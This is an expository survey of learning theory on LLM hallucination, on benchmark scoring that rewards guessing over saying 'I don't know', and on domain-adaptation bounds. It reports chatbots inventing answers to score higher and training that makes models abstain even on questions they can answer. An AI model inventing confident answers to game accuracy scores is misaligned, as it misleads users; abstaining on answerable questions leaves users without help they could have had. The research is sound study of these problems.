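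*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) defines a model's hallucination rate as the probability that it outputs something outside a set of facts. The training data all come from this set, and the learner only has to choose between two given models. The chosen model's hallucination rate must be at most slightly higher than the lower of the two models' rates.

In this construction, the possible statements are the points between 0 and 1. Model A draws points evenly at random from the left half, and model B does the same from the right half. In one possible world, the facts are the entire left half and a large but finite number of scattered points in the right half. Training examples come equally from the left half and the scattered points. Model A never hallucinates in this world. Model B has a hallucination rate of 100%, because a random point has zero probability of landing exactly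 on one of the finitely many scattered points. In the other world, the two halves swap roles.

If the number of scattered points is much larger than the square of the number of examples, the sample will probably contain no repeated points and so look the same in both worlds. For any learner and any sample size, there is a world of this kind where the learner has more than a one-in-three chance of choosing the model that always hallucinates. A larger sample from that world would eventually contain repeats and reveal which half is scattered, but the theorem allows a different world for each sample size.

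The result applies only to a learner that must choose from a fixed set of models. A learner that can output any distribution can avoid hallucinating by copying its training data. *Innovation* shows that in the Kalai–Vempala framework, a model that makes new statements instead of just copying will hallucinate with high probability, however much data it has. That depends on the framework's assumption that nearly all unseen statements are false. In the example collection, by contrast, at most one unseen number is invalid, so a learner can produce new numbers forever with a single error.

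A learner can use knowledge about the facts instead of copying. Wu and colleagues assume that the learner has a family of possible fact sets, one of which is correct, and that the family has finite VC dimension d.

1. It keeps every fact set in the family that contains all the training examples.
2. It considers only models whose hallucination rate would be at most ε for every remaining set. The true set is among them, so all these models are safe.
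3. It picks the most informative of these models. One measure of information is the probability that a model gives to statements outside the training data.

With probability at least 1 − δ′, the chosen model is at least as informative as the source of the training data if the learner sees a constant multiple of the number of examples that suffices for PAC learning with VC dimension d. The learner needs no labelled falsehoods. However, the procedure may take an impractical amount of computation, and the learner must be given a family that contains the truth.

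Even this knowledge may not help a learner that must choose from fixed models. Suppose there are two possible fact sets of 100 items each, with one item in common, and two models, each drawing evenly from a different set. If the training data contain only the shared item, the learner has at least an even chance of picking a model that hallucinates 99% of the time.

The example collection has VC dimension 1, because two numbers can never both be missing. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 numbers has a hallucination rate of at most 0.1%, whichever number is missing, and it needs no training examples. Exact breadth without hallucination is still impossible for this collection, because it requires getting every string right.

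### Learning to sample with finite data and time

*PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) replaces both exact requirements with approximate ones. Strings are sequences of n bits, and an unknown rule from a known family determines which are valid. The learner sees valid strings drawn uniformly at random. With probability at least 1 − δ′, it must produce a sampler whose probability of generating a string in any given set is within ε of that set's probability under the uniform distribution on valid strings. The sampler therefore produces an invalid string with probability at most ε, and it can't leave out any part of the language that contains more than a fraction ε of the valid strings.

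With unlimited computing time, the number of examples needed grows with the family's VC dimension, and the learner can use the smallest set of valid strings that fits the examples. Doing this quickly is much harder, because even a learner that knows the rule may need a long time to find strings that satisfy it. For example, a person can easily check whether a password opens a file but may need years to find one that does.

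Anindya De, Ilias Diakonikolas and Rocco Servedio described a method in 2015 that is fast if three subroutines are fast. The first learns the rule while making few mistakes against an adversary. The second draws random valid strings for a known rule and estimates how many exist. The third learns the rule from statistics about the data instead of individual examples. The 2026 paper proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the first subroutine doesn't always need to be fast. It replaces this subroutine with one that finds a rule to fit a batch of labelled examples, but the second subroutine must then draw strings that satisfy up to n rules at once. Under another cryptographic assumption, drawing strings for one rule at a time is not always enough. These results are closer to practice than generation in the limit, but they concern bit strings that are all equally likely, whereas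 some sentences are far more common than others.

### Detecting hallucination

If a generator can't avoid errors, a separate program might be able to detect them. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that receives valid examples one at a time and can check whether the language model can produce any given string. The detector must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the model can produce anything invalid.

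Such a detector can work from valid examples alone for a countable collection if and only if a learner can identify the collection's languages. Take the example collection and a model that can produce every number. The model hallucinates exactly when the target is missing a number. The adversary holds back a number until the detector reports a hallucination, then shows that number and holds back another. Every number eventually appears, so the model was never hallucinating, but the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms.

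The detector's task becomes easy if every possible string eventually appears with a correct label, valid or invalid. The detector reports a hallucination once it sees a string labelled invalid that the model can produce. If the model can produce invalid strings, one of them will eventually appear, and if it can't, the detector never raises an alarm. This works for every countable collection. In the example, seeing 57 labelled invalid is enough for the detector to decide. Kalavasis and colleagues show that labels also restore breadth, because a learner with labelled examples of both kinds can identify the correct language in any countable collection, as Gold had proved.

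Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for human feedback in post-training. The support is limited, since their detector may need labels for an unlimited number of strings. They also leave open how many labels are enough and what happens when some are wrong. The negative result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The detector has to judge everything the model could ever produce, and one invalid string counts as much as a million. Checking whether a single answer is true is a different task, and a program that can look the answer up has information the theorem excludes.

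### What "in the limit" leaves out

Generation in the limit puts no bound on when the errors stop. In the example, however many numbers the learner has seen, the next unseen number it outputs could be the missing one. For finite collections, Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a bound, fixed in advance, on how many examples a learner needs before it stops making errors. Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that every countable collection has a learner for which this number depends on the target language but not on the order of the examples. But no algorithm that only checks which strings belong to which candidate languages can achieve this in general, even when there are only two candidates.

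The definition also doesn't account for probability. A learner can make a billion errors and still meet the standard if it eventually stops, but not if it keeps making one error every trillion steps forever. Kalavasis and colleagues show that, when examples are drawn at random, the probability of failing to generate consistently can decrease exponentially with the number of examples for any countable collection of languages. The rate depends on the distribution, so the result doesn't give a single number of examples that is enough for every distribution.

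With a prompt, the learner can no longer choose what to write about. The learner that outputs ever larger numbers avoids errors by moving past doubtful ones, but a user could ask whether 57 is valid. Without a label or the option to abstain, the learner has to guess. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to prompts that the learner must continue, provided that every candidate language contains arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt. But a fixed number of examples, which is enough for any finite collection of languages without prompts, is no longer enough for some collections. Suppose that two languages both contain every string of a's and b's that starts with a. One also contains the odd-length strings that start with b, and the other contains the even-length ones. An adversary can show any number of strings that start with a and then ask for one that starts with b, and the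 learner can't tell from the examples whether its length should be odd or even.

Finally, the theory assigns no meaning to strings. Like Kalai and colleagues' theorems, it assumes a fixed split between valid and invalid text, though real statements can be vague, disputed or out of date. Valid output can also be useless. A chatbot that answered every message with a new, correct sum would satisfy the original definition of generation in the limit.

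## When does a model do better to guess than to say it does not know?

The lower bound on a base model's errors need not hold for a chatbot, because post-training can teach it to say "I don't know" about facts it lacks. Yet chatbots still invent answers. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for and got three different wrong answers, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". They argue that this happens because developers judge models by tests that do not penalize wrong answers, so a model that guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty.

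### Why accuracy scoring favours every guess

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and anything else, including an abstention, scores 0. Abstaining is then never the best choice, whatever probability the model assigns to each answer being correct.

1. The question has finitely many plausible answers, and at least one of them is correct.
2. The model's probabilities that each answer is correct therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is above zero.
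3. The expected score of giving that answer equals its probability, which is more than the 0 for abstaining.

A blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, which is still higher than the zero for answering "unknown". The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that searches the web still gains by guessing when the search finds no answer. The result fails only if the test accepts "unknown" as the right answer, as a few tests do for some questions.

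### Penalties and confidence thresholds

If an error loses L points and an abstention still scores 0, an answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − (1 − q)L. This is above zero exactly when q is greater than the threshold t = L/(1 + L). A test designer can therefore choose t first and set the penalty to L = t/(1 − t). C. K. Chow published a rule of this type in 1970. The table applies the threshold to an answer that is 60% likely to be right.

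| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score of answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for a threshold of t = 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. Their general formula is correct and gives 3.

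Awarding t points for an abstention and nothing for an error creates the same incentive. At t = 0.75, the answer above earns 0.6 points on average, while abstaining earns 0.75. Some exams for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, use such rules and state them in the instructions.

A model benefits from the rule only if it can estimate q. If it is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, it will answer at t = 0.75 and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

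### How benchmarks score an abstention

OpenAI's summary by Kalai and colleagues illustrates the incentive with two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

GPT-5-thinking-mini is two percentage points less accurate than o4-mini, but o4-mini makes almost three times as many errors. With any penalty above about 0.04 points per error, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score higher. With a penalty of 1, o4-mini would average −0.51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −0.04.

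The more cautious GPT-5 model had at least as much knowledge as o4-mini. For their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison and also tried a prompt that told both models never to abstain. The GPT-5 model's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its error rate also rose, from 20.8% to 76.7%.

They also examined ten benchmarks that featured on four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". SWE-bench, for example, which tests software repair, scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a faulty repair. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real user requests from 1 to 10. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with problems such as factual errors, so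 an invented answer may still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

Some testers now make the incentive to guess explicit. In its prompt for *SimpleQA Verified*, a revised version of the SimpleQA benchmark, Epoch AI tells models that there is no penalty for being wrong. Errors made under that instruction are poor evidence of how a model behaves when errors matter.

### The SimpleQA experiment with stated penalties

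Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the prompt. To see how this would affect a developer's choices, in February 2026 they asked four frontier models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, it returns the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

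In some runs, the prompt contained only the question. In others, it also included the reward for abstaining, at levels equivalent to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. For a penalty of 0, the prompt included an instruction never to abstain, so the safeguard selected the better of the two answers instead. The table gives average scores, first without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, penalty 0 | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
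|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a penalty of 1, the score is accuracy minus the error rate, so the first two columns of scores give the error rates. When the rule was unstated, the safeguard cut GPT-5's errors from 44% to 14% and Grok 4's from 47% to 15%. But it lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who advertises accuracy has a reason not to use it. When the rule was stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

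Part of that result follows from the design. At a penalty of 0, the safeguard never abstains, so its gain comes from choosing between two answers. An unstated penalty of 1 also favours the safeguard. Stating the rule lets one model guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Without a stated rule, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt told it to guess.

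The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard, none of the four abstained enough to avoid a negative score at a penalty of 3 or 9. A program that always abstained would have scored zero and beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right.

### Do leaderboards sustain hallucination?

The incentive to guess under a scoring rule is proved, but Kalai and colleagues only argue, without measuring the effect, that leaderboards shape training strongly enough to sustain hallucination. They reason that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by benchmark results, and that a few hallucination tests can't outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing.

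*TruthRL* (2025) provides good evidence that the reward used in reinforcement learning affects whether a model abstains. When wrong answers and abstentions both received −1, abstention quickly fell to almost zero. The model continued to abstain when abstentions received 0 instead. The training method compares several responses to the same question, so when both score −1, it does not favor an abstention over a wrong answer.

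But developers don't have to train on the score a leaderboard reports. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though its caution lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA. Also, the models tested with high penalties still made unwarranted guesses. If the scoring rule were the only cause, stating a penalty of 3 should have stopped them. The models may have misjudged their chances of being right, or failed to apply the rule. Earlier training for accuracy could have caused either failure, so the leaderboard argument may still be right, but changing the leaderboards might not be enough.

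### Do models follow a stated threshold?

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) presents the most detailed challenge to open rubrics. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from successive stages of post-training. At t = 0.75, all 12 scored worse than a program that always abstains.

Whether the models abstained depended much more on the prompt's wording than on the threshold. At t = 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires.

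Moon also tried to remove the need to estimate q by showing each model its own answer, stating the probability that the answer was correct, and asking whether to give it. A model that followed the rule would give an answer with a stated probability of 70% at t = 0.5 and withhold it at t = 0.9. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the models averaged 0.04. So poor estimates of q can't be the whole explanation, although two of the four model families also gave considerable weight to their own assessment of the answer.

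These were small models, and the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did abstain more at higher thresholds. However, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that a range of models kept answering almost every question on three benchmarks, even when the stated penalty made it best to abstain on many of them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that few users state a threshold, so in ordinary use a model must also judge how much an error would matter.

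### Training with error penalties

Training can make a model abstain more selectively. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that was higher for expressing uncertainty than for giving a wrong answer. The model had rarely abstained before, but after training it declined 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% in GPQA, a science benchmark. Most were questions it would otherwise have got wrong, and the number of correct answers fell by less than 15%.

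*KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" that can arise when a model receives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Early in training, many groups of responses contain only errors and abstentions. Abstentions receive the highest reward in these groups, so the model learns to abstain before it has found the correct answers.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, prove that penalties can make a model abstain even on questions it can answer. Let p be the probability that the model answers instead of abstaining. The reward and an "anchor" that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour both act on p during training, with strength proportional to p(1 − p). If answering loses points on average over the training questions, and the decisions on different questions share parameters, p can fall on easy questions as well as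 hard ones. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.001, so by then neither the reward nor the anchor can do much to raise p again.

One test of this used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and training questions on which answering everything would lose points. On 500 other questions, the model was right 94–97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. Its average training reward would rise towards zero during this fall, which would look like progress. A larger model's probability of answering fell just as quickly but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

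A common training method can also remove the effect of the chosen penalty. It generates a group of responses to each question and divides the differences in their rewards by the spread of those rewards. If one response is an answer and fifteen are abstentions, a wrong answer receives the same adjustment whether the penalty is 1 or 9, and a right answer receives an equal and opposite one. The effective penalty is therefore 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Che and colleagues suggest that *TruthRL* avoided these problems because its penalty was already 1 and because answering may not have lost reward on average in its training data.

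Attempts to train one model to follow any stated threshold have had conflicting results. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put Kalai and colleagues' rule in the prompt, with a random threshold for each training example. The model made errors less often, but it abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained a separate model for each penalty, which avoids the problem but gives each model only one level of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports fine control over a single model, with its general abilities largely intact.

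Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide whether to answer a question at each of four thresholds, t. The model answered 64% of questions at t = 0.3, 27% at t = 0.5 and 5% at t = 0.75. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at t = 0.75 from 5% to 93%.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

Che and colleagues recommend that the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. In use, a separate program withholds any answer whose confidence is below a threshold t. The training score for confidence is 1 minus the squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This score alone would reward bad answers, because a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 averages 0.79, but it would get 1 by giving an answer that is certainly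 wrong and reporting 0. Che and colleagues therefore add a larger reward for being correct.

In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from the network's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

An external threshold still needs confidence values that are calibrated to the questions being asked. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used labelled questions to convert the response into a probability, and withheld answers whose probability was below t. When the labelled questions came from the same sets as the test questions, this method beat the "I abstain" instruction at t = 0.5 for all 12 models. When they came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and the models were tested on PopQA at t = 0.75, the average score fell below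 that of always abstaining.

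## What can be guaranteed in a domain the model was not trained on?

Moon's confidence thresholds worked badly when the questions changed from TriviaQA to PopQA, and PAC bounds don't cover such a change. A bound for a new domain needs an assumption about how that domain relates to the source domain, and learning theorists have tried several.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

The best-known bound is due to Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns yes/no rules from a family H, such as spam filters that learn from the mail of existing users and then go to a new user. For every rule h in H,

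err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½d + λ,

where err_S(h) and err_T(h) are the rule's error rates in the source and target domains.

The term d is the HΔH-divergence. Any two rules in H give different answers on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The largest gap between these two shares, over all pairs of rules, is ½d. A difference between the domains therefore affects d only if it changes how often some pair of rules disagrees. For example, if one user's mail is in blue type and another's is in black, but the mail is otherwise alike, d is zero for a family of rules that ignore colour.

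The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule can achieve. It is large when the correct answers in the two domains conflict, for example when one user wants newsletters that another considers spam.

Let h* be the rule that achieves λ. The proof follows from the fact that if h is wrong about an input, then either h* is also wrong about it or the two rules disagree.

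1. The target error of h is at most err_T(h*) plus the share of target inputs on which h and h* disagree.
2. By the definition of d, that share exceeds the corresponding share of source inputs by at most ½d.
3. Wherever h and h* disagree, one of them is wrong. The share of source inputs on which they disagree is therefore at most err_S(h) + err_S(h*).
4. The total is err_S(h) + ½d + err_S(h*) + err_T(h*), and the last two terms add up to λ.

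### Which terms can a developer measure?

A developer can estimate err_S(h) from labelled source examples. The divergence does not depend on labels, so the developer can estimate it from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more accurately the classifier separates the two, the larger the estimated divergence.

In practice this estimate of d tends to be too low. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable even for simple linear rules, and a weaker classifier makes the domains look more alike than they are. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is a lower bound on d, whereas the theorem needs an upper bound.

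The estimate also needs a great deal of data. With m unlabelled inputs from each domain and a family of VC dimension D, the theorem adds a term of 4√((2D ln(2m) + ln(2/δ′))/m) to the bound. The classifiers in Ben-David and colleagues' experiments had D = 1,601, so the term is about 9.7 at m = 5,000 and falls below 0.1 only at about m = 98 million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that bounds of this general type can be valid but numerically loose for networks that fit their training data exactly.

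Estimating λ requires target labels, and a developer with enough of them could train on the target domain directly. People who use the bound therefore usually assume that λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues assumed this when they trained classifiers to label Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The assumption is reasonable there, since "excellent" is praise for both a novel and a frying pan. Classifiers trained on other products and tested on clothing reviews made more errors when the source domain was more distant, as the theory suggests. But the estimated distance from books and DVDs to clothing was by itself well above 0.5, so the bound allowed an error rate worse than random guessing.

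### Thresholds on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers and each rule is a threshold that labels inputs positive if they are at or above it and negative if they are below. Source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and their correct labels are negative below 0.5 and positive from 0.5 upwards. A learner finds the threshold 0.5, which has no source error. Target inputs are uniform on [1, 2].

The rules with thresholds 0 and 1 disagree on every source input and agree on every target input, so ½d is 1, its largest possible value. The bound on the target error is then at least 1, so it gives no information.

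The learned rule calls every target input positive. Whether it is right depends on labels that the learner never sees.

| | Target labels | Error of the learned rule | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | All positive | 0 | 0 |
| World B | Positive up to 1.5, then negative | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The source labels and all the inputs are the same in both worlds, so no learner can tell them apart. Whatever a learner answers for an input above 1.5, it is wrong in one of the worlds. These inputs make up half of the target domain, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.5, and one of them must be at least 0.25. A third world with only negative target labels would differ from World A on every target input, so any learner would have an error rate of at least 0.5 in one of those two worlds. The proof of the no-free-lunch theorem pairs labellings in the same way, but a learner in that setting could avoid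 this error by seeing more examples. More source data doesn't help here because it never includes an input above 1.

### Assumptions that are not enough

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three assumptions that might rescue the learner:

- The inputs in the two domains are similar.
- Some rule in the family has low error in both domains.
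- Covariate shift: every input has the same correct label in both domains.

"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" (Ben-David et al., 2010) considers three assumptions: covariate shift, meaning that the same labeling rule applies in the source and target domains; similar input distributions in the two domains; and the existence of a hypothesis in the chosen class with low error on both. It proves that no learner without target labels is guaranteed low target error when covariate shift is combined with only one of the other two assumptions.

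Worlds A and B both satisfy covariate shift, because each number has a single correct label. Suppose the thresholds are replaced with intervals, which are positive between two endpoints and negative elsewhere. The interval from 0.5 to 2 is perfect in World A, and the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 is perfect in World B. λ is therefore zero in both worlds, but the learner still has no way to choose between the two intervals, because the source and target inputs are too different.

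Similar inputs don't help if no rule works well in both domains. For example, suppose the source is the even numbers from 1 to 1,000, the target is the odd ones, and the rules are thresholds. Any interval contains nearly the same share of each domain, so ½d is only 0.002. If all the even numbers are labeled positive, the odd numbers could be all positive or all negative. Covariate shift holds either way, since no number belongs to both domains. In one of these two cases, any given rule is wrong on at least half the odd numbers. Labels that depend on whether a number is odd are unusual, and the theorem, like other worst-case results, does not show that learners fail under common shifts.

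Developers have tried to remove the divergence by training a neural network to map inputs from both domains to features with the same distribution. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* and *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) both give examples in which the feature distributions match and the source error is low, but the model fails in the target domain.

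In the threshold example, subtracting 1 from every target input makes the features uniform on [0, 1] in both domains, so d is zero. But the rule with threshold 0.5 then classifies target inputs below 1.5 as negative and the rest as positive, which is wrong half the time in World A and always wrong in World B. Replacing each target input x with 2 − x matches the distributions just as well, and the same rule makes no errors in World B. Unlabelled data give no reason to prefer either transformation. In World B, the subtraction reduces d from its maximum to zero but raises λ from 0.5 to 1.

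### Importance weighting

If covariate shift holds and the source domain contains every type of input found in the target, a developer can correct for the difference in frequency. Let p_S(x) and p_T(x) be the probabilities of input x in the two domains. Each source example gets the weight p_T(x)/p_S(x), and the weighted source error equals the target error:

Σ p_S(x) × (p_T(x)/p_S(x)) × error(x) = Σ p_T(x) × error(x).

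Suppose that 90% of source emails are short and 10% are long, while the target has equal numbers of each. A filter errs on 2% of short emails and 20% of long ones, so its error rate is 3.8% in the source domain and 11% in the target. Weighting short emails by 5/9 and long ones by 5 gives the target error rate of 11% from source data alone.

The method becomes unreliable when the source has few of the inputs that are common in the target. If only one source email in a thousand were long, each long email would have a weight of 500, and a few of them would determine half the estimate. Where the source has no data, p_S(x) is zero and the ratio is undefined. In the threshold example, every source input has a weight of zero, so every rule appears to have no error.

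Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the same gap undermines bounds that compare the labelling rules of the two domains, since the source domain does not determine any label where it has no inputs. They instead match source inputs mostly with nearby target inputs and compare the labels within each pair. Their bound assumes that the model's output changes only gradually as the input changes. Estimating it requires labelled data from both domains, so a developer can use it to measure a shift but not to certify a model before collecting target labels.

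Weighting can also do harm. Ben-David and colleagues' impossibility paper describes pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data in which weighting greatly improves the result on one task and ruins it on the other. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) adds that analyses of these methods often treat the ratio as known, although in practice someone has to estimate it. According to *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner), even under strong assumptions about how the domains are related, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often easy to collect.

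A learner that knows the form of the true rule may not need weights. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, presents a theorem for models that are correct at some setting of their parameters, provided the source data can identify that setting. For example, if the truth is a straight line plus random noise, measurements between 0 and 1 also determine the line between 1 and 2. The expected excess error under the theorem's formula is seven times as large on [1, 2] as on [0, 1], but it still shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of source examples. Similarly, a learner that knew the true labels followed a single threshold could rule out World B.

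### Labelled target examples

The most direct remedy is to label some target examples. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a learner that minimises α times its target error plus (1 − α) times its source error, and they derive the α that gives the best bound. With few target labels, the learner should also use source data if it has enough. Once the number of target labels reaches D/A², where D is again the VC dimension and A is the total mismatch between the domains (½d, λ and an allowance for sampling), it should ignore the source data.

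For D = 1,601 and A = 0.715, which are close to the values in the review experiments, the switch happens at about 3,130 labelled target examples. Beyond that point, using source data would only make the bound worse, even if the supply were infinite. Halving the mismatch would raise that threshold fourfold. These numbers describe the bound, not measured error, but in the experiments the α that minimised an approximation to the bound also gave low error on test reviews.

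### Several source domains

Data from several domains can help in two ways. The first is when the target resembles a mixture of the sources. If the target is a shop's reviews, half about books and half about kitchenware, it may differ from a source of only book reviews and from a source of only kitchenware reviews, but an equal mixture of the two could match it. Ben-David and colleagues prove a bound that uses the divergence between the target and the best mixture of the sources.

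Data from several domains can also reveal which patterns hold everywhere. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) study a learner that has data from a random selection of domains, such as hospitals, and must do well in new ones without further training. They assume that one of the rules the learner can choose from has an acceptable error rate, say 30%, in every domain. The learner picks the rule whose worst error across the observed domains is lowest.

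Minimising error on the pooled data would not ensure low error at every hospital. Suppose one rule errs 30% of the time at every hospital, while another is perfect at half of them and errs 50% of the time at the rest. The learner would choose the second rule because its average error is only 25%, even though it is useless at half the hospitals.

The PAC learning proof for finite families of rules also works with domains in place of examples. A rule is bad if it exceeds the tolerated error in more than a fraction γ of all domains. The probability that a bad rule stays within the tolerated error in all n random domains is at most (1 − γ)ⁿ. For 2¹⁰⁰ rules and γ = 0.1, about 720 domains are enough for 95% confidence that no bad rule does so, assuming that the learner knows each rule's error in each domain.

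For infinite families of rules, Dwork and colleagues replace the number of rules with the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of domains such that, however the set is split into two groups, some rule has an error clearly below the limit on every domain in one group and above it on every domain in the other. The number of domains needed grows roughly in proportion to this dimension. The dimension is at most a constant times the VC dimension times ln(1/α), where α is now the margin that counts as "clearly below". It can be much smaller, and is 1 if all the domains are sufficiently similar, however complicated the rules are.

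The guarantee covers new domains drawn at random from the same population as the old ones. A sample of city hospitals supports a claim about other city hospitals, but not about wartime field clinics. The guarantee also allows failure in a small share of domains, and the theorem does not identify which ones.

### Causal structure

Knowledge of how the data arise can justify transfer even when the statistical patterns change. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which the inputs are three digits, X₁, X₂ and X₃. In the source domain, the answer is X₁ − X₂ plus occasional noise, keeping only the last digit. In the target domain, it is X₃ − X₂ with the same noise. No subset of the inputs predicts the answer the same way in both domains. But a learner that knows which inputs matter in each domain, and that the operation is the same, can learn subtraction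 from source data and apply it to X₃ and X₂ without any target examples.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim extend this to chains of operations. If a learner's source domain contains examples of maximum, minimum and subtraction, and it is given the way to connect these operations, it can compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers without any examples of that task. Otherwise, it can try different combinations and use a few labelled target examples to choose between them. The number of target examples needed for fast adaptation grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps, so a chain twice as long needs about eight times as many.

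These theorems assume that no hidden factor influences several variables at once. They also assume that every combination of values has a positive probability in both domains, which excludes the situation in which importance weighting failed. Applying them requires either the causal diagram or enough target labels to do without it.

### Pretrained models

Fukuchi and colleagues ask why a larger pretrained model needs fewer examples of a new task. Suppose a network has learned to recognise beds in photographs and must now recognise them in clip art. In their framework, developers keep the network's first and last parts fixed and train a small adapter between them on labelled examples from the new domain. Their theorem assumes that some adapter would make the network nearly correct in that domain.

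Developers need fewer target examples when the adapter is simpler. The number β measures how easy the adapter is to approximate, with higher values for easier adapters. When the last part of the network is smooth enough, the error after n examples is at most about n^(−2β/(2β+1)), ignoring constants and logarithms. Ignoring the same factors, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 1,000 examples if β = 1 and about 316 if β = 2. If more pretraining raises β, it reduces the number of target labels needed. Earlier theories could not explain this reduction because, in their bounds, how fast the error fell with more target examples did not depend on the amount of pretraining.

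Experiments gave some support. On clip art, an image network with 68 million parameters did best with a one-layer adapter, while a similar network with 26 million needed a deeper one. Fukuchi and colleagues leave open how to train a model so that a simple adapter is sure to exist. The theorem explains why pretraining can help, but until someone solves that problem, it gives no assurance about a particular pretrained model.

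### Learners that may abstain or refuse

A learner that is allowed to abstain can sometimes avoid errors without target labels. One method keeps every rule that fits the source data and labels an input only when all of those rules agree. In the threshold example, the remaining thresholds all lie near 0.5 and classify every target input as positive, so the learner labels every input. If the family consists of intervals instead, the remaining rules disagree about every target input, so the learner abstains. It makes no errors in either case, as long as the family contains the true rule. In World B the true rule is an interval, so a learner that considered only thresholds would label every input and be wrong half the time.

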